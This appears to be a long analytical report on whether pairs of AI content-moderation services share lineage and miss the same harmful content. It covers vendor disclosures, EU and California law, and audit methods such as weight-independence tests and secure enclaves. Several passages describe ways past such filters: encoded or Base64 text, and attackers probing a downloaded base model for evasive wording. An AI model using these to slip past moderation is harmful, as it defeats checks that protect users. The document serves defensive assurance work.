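Mistral reveals much more about Shieldstral, a guard model that anyone can download, than about its hosted service. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) names the base model, Ministral-3B-Base-2512, and breaks down the 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million that a language model helped to write, and 4.5 million with images. The set contains fewer than 54.1 million different texts, because the team paired the same content with several questions and duplicated the harmful examples to balance the set.

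Two steps in the recipe matter for shared lineage. The team used an open-source language model to check the public datasets' labels and threw out samples where the model disagreed. They also used a language model to rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one.

Before safety training, the base model flagged nothing. After training on public data, it missed 54% of the violations in a validation set. Adding the rewritten texts cut that to 5%, although more of its flags were wrong. The improvement is probably overstated, because the same language models also generated the validation set. But it suggests that the models that write and filter the examples can influence what a classifier misses at least as much as the base model does. If two vendors used the same checker, both would discard the examples it misjudged, and their services could miss the same violations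 despite having different base models.

A vendor could also name its base model truthfully but leave out another model whose weights it merged in. Calvi and colleagues, for example, made the final Shieldstral by merging the weights of three models: one they trained on all the text data, one they trained without the synthetic taxonomy data, and Mistral's ordinary instruction-following Ministral 3B. A deployer can't tell from this how Mistral builds its hosted service, which may use an entirely different method.

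### One engine behind several brands

The company that sells a moderation service may not have built its engine. UiPath's guardrail for harmful content, mentioned earlier, runs on Azure AI Content Safety, and so do its centralized guardrails for prompt injection, personal data and intellectual property, according to UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies*. SAP's *gen_ai_hub.orchestration.models package* lists two content filters that customers can choose between, Azure Content Safety and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. Cloudflare's Guardrails product also uses Llama Guard 3 8B, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. Databricks uses the older Llama Guard 2 for its safety filter, and Snowflake announced the same engine for Cortex Guard, though Snowflake may have changed it since.

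Suppose a deployer selects SAP's Llama Guard filter and sends the same traffic through Cloudflare's Guardrails as a second check. The deployer has separate contracts with two unrelated companies. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. If two services with that miss rate failed independently, the pair would miss 119 of every 1,000 harmful items. But if both products run Llama Guard 3 on the same text with the same settings, the pair will miss all 345 that the model misses, and φ will be 1.

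In practice the two products won't match exactly. Cloudflare splits long texts into chunks and leaves out one of Llama Guard's categories, abuse of code interpreters. Suppose these differences make the products disagree on 5% of harmful items, with each missing half of those. Then 320 of every 1,000 harmful items get past both, and φ is still 0.89. Adding the second product catches 25 more items per 1,000, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would predict 226.

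The two filters on the same SAP menu could give the deployer more diversity than this pair of vendors does, because their engines come from Microsoft and Meta. The deployer also can't assume that the chatbot's host counts as a separate vendor. Microsoft says the content filter built into Azure OpenAI runs on Content Safety, so a deployer who adds Content Safety to a chatbot hosted there may be buying a second copy of a filter it already has.

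A vendor can also change the model behind a service without changing the service's name. Cloudflare warns that it may update the underlying model. Two services that use different models today could use the same one next year without either vendor announcing that they share it.

Meta's licence reveals some of these relationships through the "Built with" notice. The terms in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* also require a company that trains a model on Llama's outputs and makes it available to begin that model's name with "Llama". Few other rules require a company to reveal a teacher model. But a missing notice proves little, since the vendor may have overlooked the requirement or used a model with a looser licence.

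### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring useful disclosure. Since August 2, 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. The Commission's template calls for the names of large public datasets and of any general-purpose models used to generate synthetic training data. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025. These include GPT-4o, so its summary is not due yet.

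The duty probably doesn't cover the moderation service itself. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission gives a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one that doesn't qualify, however much computing power was used to train it. A classifier that only scores text for harm seems similar. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, but the guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a classifier should normally take far less. The deployer may therefore get a summary of the base model's training data, but not of the safety datasets and labels used to make it a classifier.

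Article 53 also requires the model's provider to give information, including the type and origin of the training data, to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. This helps a moderation vendor that uses another company's base model, but the vendor has no matching duty to pass the information on to its customers.

Article 25 could apply to the classifier directly, but only when the classifier is part of a high-risk system, such as a tool that interviews job applicants. The company responsible for that system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. A customer-service chatbot is usually not high-risk, so most deployers can't use this provision. A deployer that can use it could reasonably argue that lineage is necessary information. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and accepts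 technical redundancy as a way to achieve this, and a second copy of the same engine adds very little redundancy. However, Article 25 also protects trade secrets, which a vendor could cite in response. Article 25 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A deployer signing a contract now should therefore not count on it.

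Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, the rough number of data points, and whether they used synthetic data. AWS appears to have written its disclosure to meet this law, but its estimate that datasets range "from thousands to trillions of data points" is too general to reveal much. A moderation service that returns only scores generates no content, so it probably falls outside the law. A vendor might also invoke the exemption for systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. Even where the law applies, it does not require developers to disclose the base model.

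### Bills of materials and transparency scores

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, based on the parts lists that software companies already exchange. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have supported machine-learning models since 2023 and 2024 respectively. In SPDX, a vendor can record that one model descends from another, or that it was trained or tested on a particular dataset. A deployer with such a list from each vendor could search for shared entries in seconds.

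The formats don't require vendors to fill them in, and none of the vendor documents above is a bill of materials. Searching the lists for matching names can also miss shared data. One vendor may list an English hate speech dataset, while the other lists a larger collection that includes a translated copy of it. The search would miss this overlap unless the lists also recorded where each dataset came from.

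The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 questions. The average was about 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the questions had changed. The index covers developers' main models rather than their moderation services, so at best it describes the models those services are built on. One item is still relevant to moderation. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral 0 for disclosing the main sources of usage data in its training, and quotes terms that let the company use data flagged by its automated moderation to improve its products. If two vendors both had such terms, a deployer that sent them the same traffic could become a source of shared training data.

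### A disclosure that would support separate lineage

The draft below is illustrative. Each vendor would complete it for the exact version that it serves, and attach it to the contract.

1. We built the engine ourselves, or we use the following engine from the following company. This includes any fallback and any model that handles only some languages or long texts.
2. These are all the models whose weights went into the service, with their versions, including any that we merged in.
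3. These models wrote, translated, labelled or filtered our training examples.
4. We used these public datasets and these suppliers of private data. We did or did not train on customers' traffic.
5. These firms or teams labelled the data, under the attached instructions.
6. The service also uses these blocklists and fixed rules, from these sources.
7. We used these test sets to choose between versions and to set default thresholds.
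8. We put the same questions to our suppliers. To the best of our knowledge the answers are complete and correct, and we have marked every question that a supplier did not answer.
9. We will give 30 days' written notice before changing anything in items 1 to 6, and offer both versions during that time. If we have to make an urgent fix, we will give notice within two days.
10. If an answer turns out to be wrong, we will correct it, pay for a new joint-miss test, and let the customer leave without penalty.

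Item 6 is there because a keyword list, like a model, can come from a third party. Microsoft, for example, supplies a built-in list of profanities with Content Safety Studio, the service's online tool. The 30 days in item 9 should be enough for a deployer that has kept its labelled test items and can send them to the old and new versions side by side, but not for a small platform that had to collect 1,000 new harmful items.

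The warranty in item 8 is limited to the vendor's knowledge because few vendors can promise more. A vendor that builds on an open model may not know what data that model was trained on, and the mistaken description of a Pythia model, mentioned earlier, shows that developers can be wrong about their own products. A warranty compensates the deployer for a wrong answer, but checking the answer independently requires an auditor. Even a limited warranty would be a change for some sellers. Cloudflare tells customers that Llama Guard comes "as-is without any representations, warranties, or guarantees".

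A vendor that hasn't seen its rival's list can't tell whether the two services share anything, so the deployer has to compare the lists. It should decide beforehand what counts as an overlap. Most large language models are trained on crawls of the public web, so almost any pair would fail a test that counted shared web data. It would be more useful for the deployer to count shared base models, teacher models, safety datasets and labelling firms, and report general web data separately. If the lists share none of the counted items, the deployer can write that the vendors disclosed no common component, and name the questions that suppliers left unanswered.

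### Why vendors hold back

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their data secret. When Mistral announced Shieldstral, it said that data determines a safety model's quality, and a competitor with the full list of datasets, teachers and instructions could copy much of the work. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets. Vendors may also have promised their data suppliers confidentiality, or may worry that a list of sources will attract copyright claims.

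The risk of misuse is a better reason for keeping some items secret than others. An attacker who knows that a service started from an open model can download that model and look for wording that might get past the service, without sending the service any suspicious queries. The labelling instructions would help an attacker even more, because they show what the vendor does and doesn't count as unsafe. But the risk has not stopped OpenAI, Cloudflare and Databricks from publishing the simplest item, the name of their base model or engine. Vendors could disclose the rest to customers in confidence.

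A vendor that won't list the models and datasets it used could still give a partial answer. The deployer might send both vendors the same checklist of 50 common guard models, teacher models and safety datasets, and ask each to tick the ones it used. A vendor that wants to reveal less could say only whether it used any of the items the other vendor has agreed to name. Or both could give full lists to a lawyer or testing firm that reports only the overlap. This would keep most of each list secret, though a reported overlap would tell each vendor something about its rival.

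### Why full disclosure would not predict joint misses

Shieldstral's development shows how little a deployer can learn about failures from a list of a model's components. Two of the models that the team merged had the same developer, base model and public training data, and differed mainly in the synthetic examples. One missed 54% of the violations in the validation set and the other missed 5%. The violations that both missed can't be more than 5% of the total, so the stricter model must have caught at least 49 of every 54 that the other let through, and φ can't have exceeded 0.21. The comparison is a little unfair, because the stricter model also raised more false alarms and had trained on the kind of examples in the validation set, but a deployer who read only the disclosure list would have expected the two models to miss many of the same violations.

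Two services can also fail together when their lists have no entry in common. In the earlier calculation with easy and hard items, two services with nothing in common both missed about 68 of every 1,000 harmful items, because the same items were hard for both. Real services have such gaps. Mistral warns in its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, that encoded or transliterated text can make the model less reliable, and Google's Model Armor does not decode Base64. If a deployer paired the two, their lists could be complete and truthful and share no entry, yet both services could still miss much of the same encoded text.

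The lists are more useful for deciding what to test. If both vendors trained on the same hate speech dataset, the deployer can look for the kinds of content the dataset leaves out or labels badly, and collect extra examples for the joint-miss test. If both started from base models trained mostly on English, the extra examples should be in the other languages the deployer's users write in.

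## What could an auditor with inside access establish?

An auditor with inside access to both vendors could check much of what a deployer has to take on trust: whether the two models come from the same base model, how much safety data they share, and who supplied the labels. But the auditor couldn't work out from this how often both services miss the same content, so the audit would still need to test that directly. Most of the techniques for such an audit already exist, though nobody seems to have used them on a pair of moderation services.

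### Comparing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, and two models fine-tuned from one base model both keep traces of its random start. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for those traces. (This is a different team from the one behind the rank-based API test.) Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent:

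$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

Treating only the starting weights as random makes any two models with separate random starts count as independent, whether or not they fail independently.

The exact test relies on the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. If someone shuffles the units and rearranges their connections to match, the model gives the same answers as before. The usual random starts and training algorithms don't favour any order either, so each shuffled copy of model A was as likely to come out of training as A itself. If model B is unrelated to A, B should therefore be no closer to A than to A's shuffled copies. The auditor makes $T$ shuffled copies $A_1, \dots, A_T$, measures the similarity $s$ between each copy's weights and B's, and calculates

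$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } s(A_t, B) \ge s(A, B)}{T+1}$$

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether paired units hold the same position in both models. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. Both versions give exact p-values whatever data the models were trained on.

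Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The faster test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. After splitting off from Llama 2, one of the related models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from Llama 2, its base model, than two unrelated models were.

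The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, and a vendor could defeat it by shuffling its model's units after training. A second version avoids both problems. Many language models have layers in which each unit receives two signals and multiplies them. The auditor matches units in one model with units in the other twice, once using each signal, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. Shuffling doesn't help the vendor, because it moves both signals together. This version has no guaranteed p-value, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and its results on every related pair were close to zero. It still worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

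This would show whether two services share a base model much more convincingly than any black-box probe could, but it would not detect shared data or a shared teacher. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from separate random starts, the tests correctly found no relationship. The tests also count two models as independent if one learned from the other's outputs. They could therefore classify two guard models as independent even if both had learned the same mistakes from the same teacher.

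The auditor may also have trouble getting the weights. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's hosted model may never have had the weights, so that company would have to cooperate too. If the vendors won't allow their weights on the same machine, the auditor could visit each vendor separately and compare its model with a list of open base models. That would reveal a shared open base model but not a shared closed one.

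### Counting shared training data

To find shared data, an auditor could use *private set intersection*, which counts the texts that two datasets have in common without revealing the rest. In one common method, each vendor converts its texts to numbers with the same public formula, raises each number to a secret power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The vendors then swap results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's numbers. The order of the two powers doesn't affect the result, so identical texts become identical numbers.

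Suppose the prime is 23, the secret powers are 3 for vendor A and 5 for vendor B, and both hold a text that converts to 3. A computes 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. B then computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. When B goes first, it computes 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and A then computes 13³ = 2,197, which also leaves 12. The results are equal, so the auditor counts one match. With primes hundreds of digits long, neither vendor can feasibly work back to the other's texts.

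A single changed comma would prevent an exact match, so the auditor also has to look for near-duplicates. The usual approach breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words and measures what share of the runs two texts have in common. A technique called MinHash turns those runs into short codes, which similar texts are likely to share, and the vendors can compare the codes privately in the same way. The length of the runs matters for moderation data because posts are short. If two 20-word posts differ by one word in the middle, they share 11 of their 21 distinct five-word runs, and a typical setup (20 groups of five codes) would catch the pair about 55% of the time. With two-word runs, it would catch the pair almost every time, but neither setting would catch a translation.

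An overlap check might go like this, with invented numbers. Vendor A has 200,000 safety examples and vendor B has 500,000. The auditor finds 12,000 exact matches and another 18,000 near-duplicates, so 15% of A's examples have an exact or near match in B's set. Both vendors let the auditor read the shared texts, since each already has a copy. People relabel a random 600 of them and find that A's label is wrong on 48, B's is wrong on 45, and both are wrong on 36. If the mistakes were independent, both labels would be wrong on about four. Both vendors could have mislabeled some of the same texts because those texts are hard to label, so the auditor traces the labels and finds that both vendors had downloaded the same public dataset and kept its labels.

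The auditor can't convert that 15% into a joint miss rate, because a few shared bad labels could cause more joint misses than many shared good ones. But the 36 texts show which mistakes both services may have learned, so the deployer knows what to add to the joint-miss test.

Contracts and invoices can reveal connections between vendors that a search for shared training texts would miss. For example, the same firm may have labeled entirely different texts for both vendors under similar instructions. Bills from model providers and the scripts that generated synthetic examples would show which teacher models each vendor used. The auditor should also check the datasets against the training logs, because a vendor could leave embarrassing data out of what it hands over.

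### Keeping both vendors' secrets

Weight tests need both models in one place, which few vendors would accept on an ordinary computer. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that runs the computer can't read it. Enclaves also support *remote attestation*, which lets an outsider confirm that the expected program is running without inspecting the machine (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The chip signs a fingerprint of the software, and each vendor checks that fingerprint against code both have approved before sending in its weights and data. The enclave could run the weight tests and the data comparison, including a search for translated texts, and release only the results.

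*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial with two organisations' real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit, supplied unpublished prompts from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The model ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software used in the trial, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

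The trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues say an enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. If Google, Microsoft or AWS is one of the two vendors, the other vendor will probably want the enclave to run in someone else's cloud.

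Computing costs are unlikely to prevent an audit. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a prototype that ties a signed test result to fingerprints of the exact model, test code and dataset. Their enclave had no GPU, so it was slow and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Even so, testing 1,000 harmful posts of 100 tokens each would cost about $6 per service. Coordinating people takes more time than computing. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal with a small public model and five rows of data. With everyone on a call, agreeing on and running one test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing.

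A deployer can already run a joint-miss test through the vendors' APIs, but this reveals the test items to both vendors. If the test ran in an enclave, the items would stay secret, so one expensive set of 25,000 labelled items could be reused for many deployers and several versions of each service.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

Vendors often answer customers' assurance questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Neither covers failure correlation, and only ISO/IEC 42001 covers anything close to lineage.

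In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The auditor may check that a moderation vendor assesses its suppliers and approves software changes, but the criteria don't require the auditor to find out which base model the vendor used or who labelled its data.

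ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and the standard's list of controls includes recording where data came from and managing suppliers, so a certified vendor is more likely to have the records that a lineage auditor needs. The certificate shows that the vendor has a process for keeping records, but not what the records contain or how they compare with a competitor's.

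Newer schemes add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2 with a certificate for AI agents and quarterly retesting. Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, praises the offering but warns that customers can mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. A deployer with a clean report from each vendor could easily mistake the two reports for an endorsement of the pair.

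### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. There are too many possible inputs to try, the results depend on which ones the auditor picks, and the auditor can't study a system's parts separately. With full access to the weights (*white-box* access), an auditor can search for failures far more efficiently. *Outside-the-box* access adds the training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor can't evaluate the training data from the weights alone, so the weight tests need to be combined with the data comparison and contract review.

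*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because it shows how the system behaves. That defence seems right for a deployer that wants to know the joint miss rate on its own traffic.

White-box access would help more in testing the pair against determined attackers. An auditor who had both models could use their weights to guide a search for a single rewording of a harmful post that gets past both. If the search succeeded on 60 of 100 posts, the deployer would know that the pair is weak against a capable attacker, whatever its joint miss rate on ordinary traffic. If it failed on all 100, a better search might still succeed.

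*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels are meant for whole companies that build the most capable models, so the last column below adapts them to a pair of moderation services.

| Level | Typical access | Rough cost | What it could add for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API access to several versions, some internal information, company statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Joint-miss test on named versions; lineage mostly on the vendors' word |
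| AAL-2 | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs and data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Spot checks of lineage and shared data |
| AAL-3 | Full weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Weight tests, full data comparison, prompt notice of changes |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if a vendor tries to deceive the auditor |

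In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 with enough investment. They count the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. A lineage audit of two small classifiers would need the deep access of AAL-3, but only to a small part of each company, so it should cost much less than the table suggests, though nobody has published a price.

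Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. In a lineage audit, an engineer who remembers where an old dataset came from may be more useful than the contract archive.

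### Cooperation, cost and new versions

Both vendors have to agree to the audit, and each has reason to fear that its secrets will reach the other. A vendor also gains little from learning that its product resembles a competitor's. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which is some precedent for cooperation. A large customer could make the audit a condition of purchase, but a small one probably couldn't.

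Even the cheapest level in the table costs far more than most deployers could justify, especially as OpenAI and Mistral offer moderation for free. Sharing the work would help, because an auditor could compare all ten pairs among five vendors with only five sets of weights and records. Customers could pay jointly, as nuclear operators do when they survey common suppliers. If the vendors pay, they may pick a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* makes a similar complaint that AI safety claims in general rest on companies' own tests or on assessors they chose.

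A new version of either service could change whether the two fail independently. If each vendor releases two versions a year, the pair changes four times a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. The deployer could use attestation to detect when that happens. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models and publishes which model versions it has approved, in a form that outsiders can verify. A content-safety vendor could publish its approved versions in the same way.

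The auditor wouldn't have to start again each time a vendor replaces its model. If the weight test shows that A's new model descends from its old one, A probably hasn't switched to B's base model, and the auditor can concentrate on the new data. The auditor would still have to repeat the joint-miss test.

### What the auditor could sign

This illustrative statement uses the invented overlap figures above and the joint-miss results for services A and B.

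> We examined version 4.2 of service A and version 2.0 of service B in November 2026. We found no sign that the two models' weights have a common origin, but our test cannot detect a shared teacher model or shared training data. Of vendor A's 200,000 safety examples, 30,000 also appear, exactly or nearly, in vendor B's. Most of these come from one public dataset, and both vendors kept its labels. We checked both sets against the vendors' training logs but did not search for translations. The contracts and invoices we saw name no teacher model or labelling firm that both vendors used, but we did not trace subcontractors. We also tested both services on 1,000 harmful items from the deployer's October traffic, at the deployer's thresholds. Both services missed the same 46 items, a joint miss rate of 4.6% (95% interval 3.4% to 6.1%). These findings are valid only until either vendor changes its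 model.

The auditor could not sign this one:

> Services A and B have nothing in common and fail independently. Customers may multiply their miss rates.

In this example, the auditor's own results contradict the claim that the two services fail independently. The auditor couldn't sign that claim after a cleaner audit either, because almost any two language models learned partly from the same public web pages, and no auditor can trace every label back to the person who wrote it. Even if only 10 of the 1,000 items had got past both services, as independence predicts, the auditor could say only that the joint miss rate was below 1.7%, with 95% confidence, for the versions and traffic tested.

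## How have other industries accepted components they could not inspect?

Few deployers will get an audit of both vendors, but engineers in other industries have long relied on programs and parts they couldn't fully inspect. None of the precedents below supports multiplying two failure rates just because the suppliers are different companies. Software researchers measured joint failures directly, reliability engineers assume that components share some fraction of their failures, and British nuclear inspectors limit what an operator may claim. Most of these methods depend on a component that rarely fails, stays the same after testing and faces nobody trying to defeat it, and a hosted moderation service doesn't meet those conditions.

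### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independent failure is an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

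The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

The published counts imply that a randomly chosen pair of programs would fail together on about 13 inputs per million, compared with about 0.4 if their failures were independent. But pairs varied widely. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed together. Those 54 pairs weren't necessarily better than independent, because independence predicts less than one joint failure for each. Still, you can infer little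 about a particular pair from an average over other pairs.

Some joint failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, and checked only for an angle of zero. The specification caused neither mistake. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the programmers named similar parts when asked what they had found difficult.

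Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of building systems from several versions of a program, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

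Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Their own programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The best answer to the critics was a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. It used 20 programs, 921,000 test inputs and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part.

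Adding a second or third version can still reduce failures. According to the reply, a majority vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, a seventeenth of the average program's failure rate. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.0001%.

A joint-miss test is much the same as Knight and Leveson's experiment, with two systems instead of 27. Correlation is easier to detect between moderation services because they fail much more often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. That argument doesn't apply to a service that misses several per cent of harmful content. Knight and Leveson checked answers against a trusted 28th program, but the deployer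 has no equivalent, so people have to supply the right answers. Their programs also stayed the same throughout five months of testing, and few vendors would promise to leave a service unchanged for that long.

### Bugs in rival databases

Knight and Leveson commissioned their programs, but a deployer has to choose from finished products. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) studied that situation in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, using four SQL database servers. Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server were closed source, while PostgreSQL and Interbase were open source.

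The team collected 181 public bug reports that each included a short script of commands that should make the product fail. They ran each script on the product it was reported for and on any of the other three that had the necessary features. Only 12 bugs made two products fail, and none affected more than two. In four of those 12 cases, both products gave the same wrong answer without an error message, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the fault. In a second study of 92 reports on newer releases of the open-source products, five bugs affected two products and none affected more.

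The studies also show the effect shared lineage can have. Firebird, one of the products in the second study, descends from Interbase and inherited much of its code.

| Pair | Bugs that made at least one fail | Bugs that made both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Firebird 1.0 and Interbase 6.0 | 84 | 57 |
| PostgreSQL 7.2 and PostgreSQL 7.0 | 93 | 35 |
| Firebird 1.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 65 | 2 |
| Interbase 6.0 and PostgreSQL 7.0 | 77 | 1 |

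The related products shared 68% of the bugs in the first row, while unrelated products shared at most 3%. A deployer can't expect two moderation services to share as few errors as the unrelated databases did. Much of a database's behaviour depends on code that one company's programmers wrote, and an error in that code is unlikely to appear in a rival's product. Classifiers learn from examples, often of the same kinds, and general-purpose models from different vendors have shown far more overlap in their errors than the unrelated databases did.

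These counts also can't give a joint failure rate. As Gashi and colleagues point out, a bug report doesn't show how many failures the bug caused, and one bug may affect customers daily while another affects almost nobody. Customers are also more likely to report a crash than a subtly wrong answer. In the first study, 70 of the 181 bugs concerned features that only one of the four products had, so the scripts for those bugs couldn't test the other three products.

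No comparable public record exists for moderation services, and one seems unlikely to appear. A database bug can be judged against a published standard or the product's own specification, but whether a post is harmful depends on each deployer's policy. A vendor can usually correct a database bug by changing a few lines of code, whereas a missed post is one of many errors in a trained model, and the next version may fix it by accident or bring it back. Publishing the missed post would also spread harmful text and show attackers what gets through. Gashi and colleagues could install old database releases on their own computers, but a researcher might be unable to repeat a test of a moderation service because the vendor may have replaced the model.

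Secrecy limited the evidence even for database servers. *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers* (Gashi, Popov and Strigini, 2004) included only 18 Oracle bugs because most of Oracle's bug reports lacked the scripts needed to reproduce them.

A deployer can keep a private record instead. Whenever a user complaint or a human reviewer reveals a miss by service A, the deployer can save the text, the date and any version information, and send the text to service B the same day. After 200 items, it could roughly estimate how many of A's known misses B catches. The estimate would probably be too high, because people are least likely to report the subtle items that both services miss. But the record takes little work and would provide useful examples for the next joint-miss test.

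### Commercial parts in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants can use ordinary commercial parts for safety work after a formal process called *commercial-grade dedication*. Arndt (2019), in *Dedication of Digital COT Components for Use in U.S. Nuclear Industry*, says this process gives "reasonable assurance" that a part will perform its safety function. If a part passes, the plant may treat it as equivalent to one designed for nuclear use. The supplier doesn't have to follow the special quality rules for nuclear suppliers, but whoever dedicates the part does, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group.

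The buyer first lists the part's *critical characteristics*, the properties it needs to do its job, and then verifies them by one or more of four methods. The last column below gives the suggested nearest equivalent for a moderation service.

| Method | With an ordinary part | With a moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Measure and test samples on delivery | Run a joint-miss test |
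| Survey of the supplier | Check that the supplier's quality controls cover the critical characteristics | Audit how the vendor collects data, labels it and releases versions |
| Verification at the source | Watch the supplier make or test the batch | Have an auditor observe the training and testing of the version in use |
| Performance record | Review how the part has performed in similar use | Review the deployer's record of past misses |

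Digital equipment needs extra care because a buyer usually can't test every input. The critical characteristics therefore include *dependability*, which covers what a test on delivery can't establish, such as how carefully the maker designed the software and controls changes to it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) adds in its guidance that a plant's owner must know enough about how a device works to anticipate how it could fail.

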